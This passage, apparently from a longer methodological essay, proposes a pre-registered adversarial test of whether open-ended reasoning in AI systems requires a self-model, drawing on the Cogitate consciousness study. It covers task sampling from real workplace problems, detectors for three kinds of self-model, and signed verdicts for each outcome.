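Scientists who study consciousness have gone further in agreeing on the terms of a test. In 2018, supporters of two rival theories met with researchers who favored neither, and they designed experiments together in what is called an adversarial collaboration. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the brain is central to this. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly toward the back of the brain.

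The theorists had to turn these ideas into predictions about what instruments would record while people looked at pictures for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and in sync for as long as the picture was visible. Supporters of the workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. The group registered the predictions before collecting the data, and laboratories without a stake in either theory ran the experiments.

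*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) reports results from 256 people. Each theory had some successes and at least one serious failure. The researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, and they mostly didn't find the burst of activity that global neuronal workspace theory predicted when the picture disappeared.

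Neither side gave up its theory. Each emphasized the predictions that had held and looked for the cause of the failures in the measurements or the design. Duhem would have expected this, since the predictions also depended on assumptions about electrodes and about what people were attending to. Critics of integrated information theory discounted the results too. After the first findings became public in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter that called the theory pseudoscience. They said the experiments had tested predictions with little logical connection to its core ideas, so even a complete success would have done little to support it.

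The theorists had agreed on what each theory predicted, but not on which of their beliefs they would give up if a prediction failed. Necessity claims make this easier. The claim that reasoning requires a self-model rules out any reasoner without one, so the two sides don't have to argue about whether the prediction follows from the claim. They do have to agree on how to recognize a reasoner that has no self-model.

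### Drawing the tasks

One could test "open-ended reasoning requires a self-model" as the claim that no system without a self-model can do open-ended reasoning within stated limits on storage and computation. These limits rule out a giant table of ready-made replies. Both sides can negotiate the numbers, but they must settle them before the test begins.

The developers first freeze the system, including its harness and tools, and leave a copy with the judge. The judge then chooses 400 workers at random from a national employment survey. Each worker supplies the last problem they had at work that took between an hour and three days, could be done on a computer, and had no obvious way to solve it. They hand over the emails and files they started with rather than a tidy question. Roitblat complains that people often do the hard part of a problem when they put it into a form that a machine can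 handle, and this rule leaves that part to the machine.

Two other people in the same line of work attempt each problem with the same files, software and time. A panel then marks every solution as acceptable or not, without knowing which came from the system. Suppose people produce acceptable work 60% of the time. The system passes if it scores at least 60% and fails if it scores 50% or less. With 400 tasks, chance can easily shift its score by five points, so a score in between leads to a second draw of 400 tasks. If the combined score is still in between, the test is inconclusive.

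Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out in *On the Measure of a Model* that two systems can have the same average score when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The system being tested should therefore also reach at least three quarters of the human success rate on the one-third of tasks that people found hardest.

Some problems, such as whether to finish a job alone or ask a colleague for help, will depend on facts about whoever is solving them. The earlier theorems suggest that a self-model is most likely to matter for these problems. The random draw determines how many of them the test includes, so the defender can't fill the test with them and the critic can't remove them all.

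### Looking for three kinds of self-model

Each of the three senses of "self-model" needs its own version of the claim and its own detector. In every version, a signal inside the system counts as a self-model only if it carries the right information and changing it alters what the system does. The system includes anything the harness records, because otherwise a developer could move the self-model into a log file and claim that the network has none.

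In the test for an action tag, the system works in a folder that a second program can also edit. The judge finds moments when both would make the same change, lets one of them make it, and removes any label showing which one did. The system has an action tag if researchers can tell from its internal activity which one made the change, and if altering that signal affects whether the system treats the change as its own.

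For the competence model, the system plays Ackerman's Delegate Game, answering each of 2,500 short questions or passing it to a partner. The researchers score it by his partial correlation, this time also controlling for how hard other systems find each question. Because a system may represent its limits internally but still tend not to pass questions, they also search its internal activity for a signal that predicts its success, and use the higher of the two correlations.

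To test for a situated self-model, the judge gives the system notices to read while it works. One notice is that server 14 will shut down at three o'clock, and the system can find out from its settings that it is running on server 14. A system that represents itself as a thing in the world should save its work before then. Other notices concern a server that holds files it needs, or one unrelated to its task. The judge uses 200 notices of each type, covering ten kinds of fact, including the system's deadlines, its permissions and what its colleagues think of its work, so that the system can't pass with one narrow rule.

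| Version | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Action tag | Researchers identify who made the change in at least 75% of 1,000 new cases | They do so in no more than 53%, about what guessing would give |
| Competence model | Correlation above 0.14 | Correlation below 0.06 |
| Situated self-model | Acts on notices about itself at least 50 points more often than on irrelevant ones | The gap is under 10 points, though it acts on at least 90% of notices about servers it needs |

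Any result in between is inconclusive. The correlations leave a margin of about 0.04 on either side of 0.1, roughly the error to expect from 2,500 questions. The last condition in the table guards against mistaking a system that ignores every notice for one that lacks a self-model.

Testers must check the detectors on known systems before using them on the real candidate. For each sense, defenders build 60 systems that have the ingredient but hide it as well as possible, and critics build 60 that lack it but seem to have it. One pair might be a network that reads a table of its own past scores and an identical network that reads another network's scores. To imitate Byrnes's oracle, critics could build a program that stores a full description of the machine on server 14 but never links that description to its own actions. The judge shuffles the systems, and the testers classify them blind.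 If a detector finds the ingredient in all 60 systems that have it, its true miss rate is probably below 5%, because a detector with a 5% miss rate would find all 60 only about one time in twenty.

A self-model that arises in training may still be harder to find than one somebody built. Letting the defenders hide the built one reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### A verdict for every outcome

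The two sides sign a separate copy of the verdicts for each sense of "self-model", so nobody can answer a refutation in one sense by pointing to a success in another.

| | Self-model present | Self-model absent |
|---|---|---|
| **System passes the tasks** | The claim survives. This is one more confirming case, and it doesn't show that the self-model was needed. | The claim is false for this sense, these tasks and this budget. |
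| **System fails the tasks** | No bearing on the claim, which never said that a self-model was enough. | Consistent with the claim, but weak support, since the system may have failed for another reason. |

Defenders will be most tempted by the result in the bottom right cell. Researchers could make that result more informative by testing a twin that keeps its self-model but has lost something unrelated of similar size. Even if this twin passes, defenders can say only that the result supports their claim.

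The claim's proponents must concede the most in the top right cell. They sign a verdict that the claim is false, and if they later propose a narrower one, they must present it as a new claim and test it separately. The critics agree that a refutation applies only to what the test covered.

Defenders are most likely to win the action tag version, but that win would also be the least informative. Workers often have to decide whether a fault came from their own last change or from someone else's, and Bennett's theorem about remembering one's actions already implies that a system without a tag will get some of these cases wrong. A critic might concede this version rather than pay to test it.

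### What each side could refuse to sign

A defender could reasonably reject the three-day limit if she had always meant reasoning that stretches over years. She could also object if engineers correct the system's weak points during the test, since the self-model might be in their heads. And she could ask for better detectors if the available ones had missed the self-models in several systems her side built. But if she can't describe any search, however thorough, that would convince her that a self-model was absent, she isn't ready to make a claim about what reasoning requires.

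The critic has good grounds to reject any definition that credits a system with a self-model just because it reasons well. He can also insist on a deadline for finding a self-model, since the defenders could otherwise keep looking forever after a machine had passed. He might object to the human comparison if people were allowed outside help and the machine wasn't. But he would be unreasonable to demand that everyone accept a chatbot's statement that it has no self, or to insist on choosing the tasks himself.

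Twelve hundred attempts at real work, 360 specially built systems and a panel of markers would be expensive. A small research group might only manage the competence version with fewer tasks. A smaller test is still worth running if both sides widen the inconclusive range to allow for having fewer tasks.

### Can anyone fix "open-ended" in advance?

A defender may object that a set of tasks fixed in advance can't test open-ended reasoning. Such reasoning is supposed to cope with tasks nobody listed, and a system can pass the test by preparing only for the listed ones.

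This is a good argument against a fixed list, but the test fixes only a rule for drawing tasks, and nobody draws them until the system is frozen. Dhar and colleagues make the same distinction when they define generality as average performance across a whole distribution of tasks:

E_G(M) = 𝔼_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here M is the system, Q is the distribution from which the judge draws a task t, and f_M(t) is the system's score on t, from 0 to 1. They illustrate it with an engineer who assumes a robot will only play handball and badminton, and whose robot then fails at polo. If developers know only that the judge will pick from everything people do at work, they can't prepare for any particular task, so they have to build a system that can handle whichever one the judge picks.

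Someone still has to choose Q. A pool drawn from a national employment survey leaves out childhood, friendship and most of art. It also favors problems that already exist, while a defender might care most about problems nobody has had yet. She can ask for a different pool, such as questions scientists first raise after the system is frozen, and the result will then apply to that pool.

A critic can't reasonably say that no finite sample could ever show open-ended reasoning, because she counts people as open-ended reasoners on the evidence of a finite number of solved problems. If she thinks that such reasoning shows itself only in projects that last a year, she can include year-long projects in the pool of test problems, but the test will then take a year.
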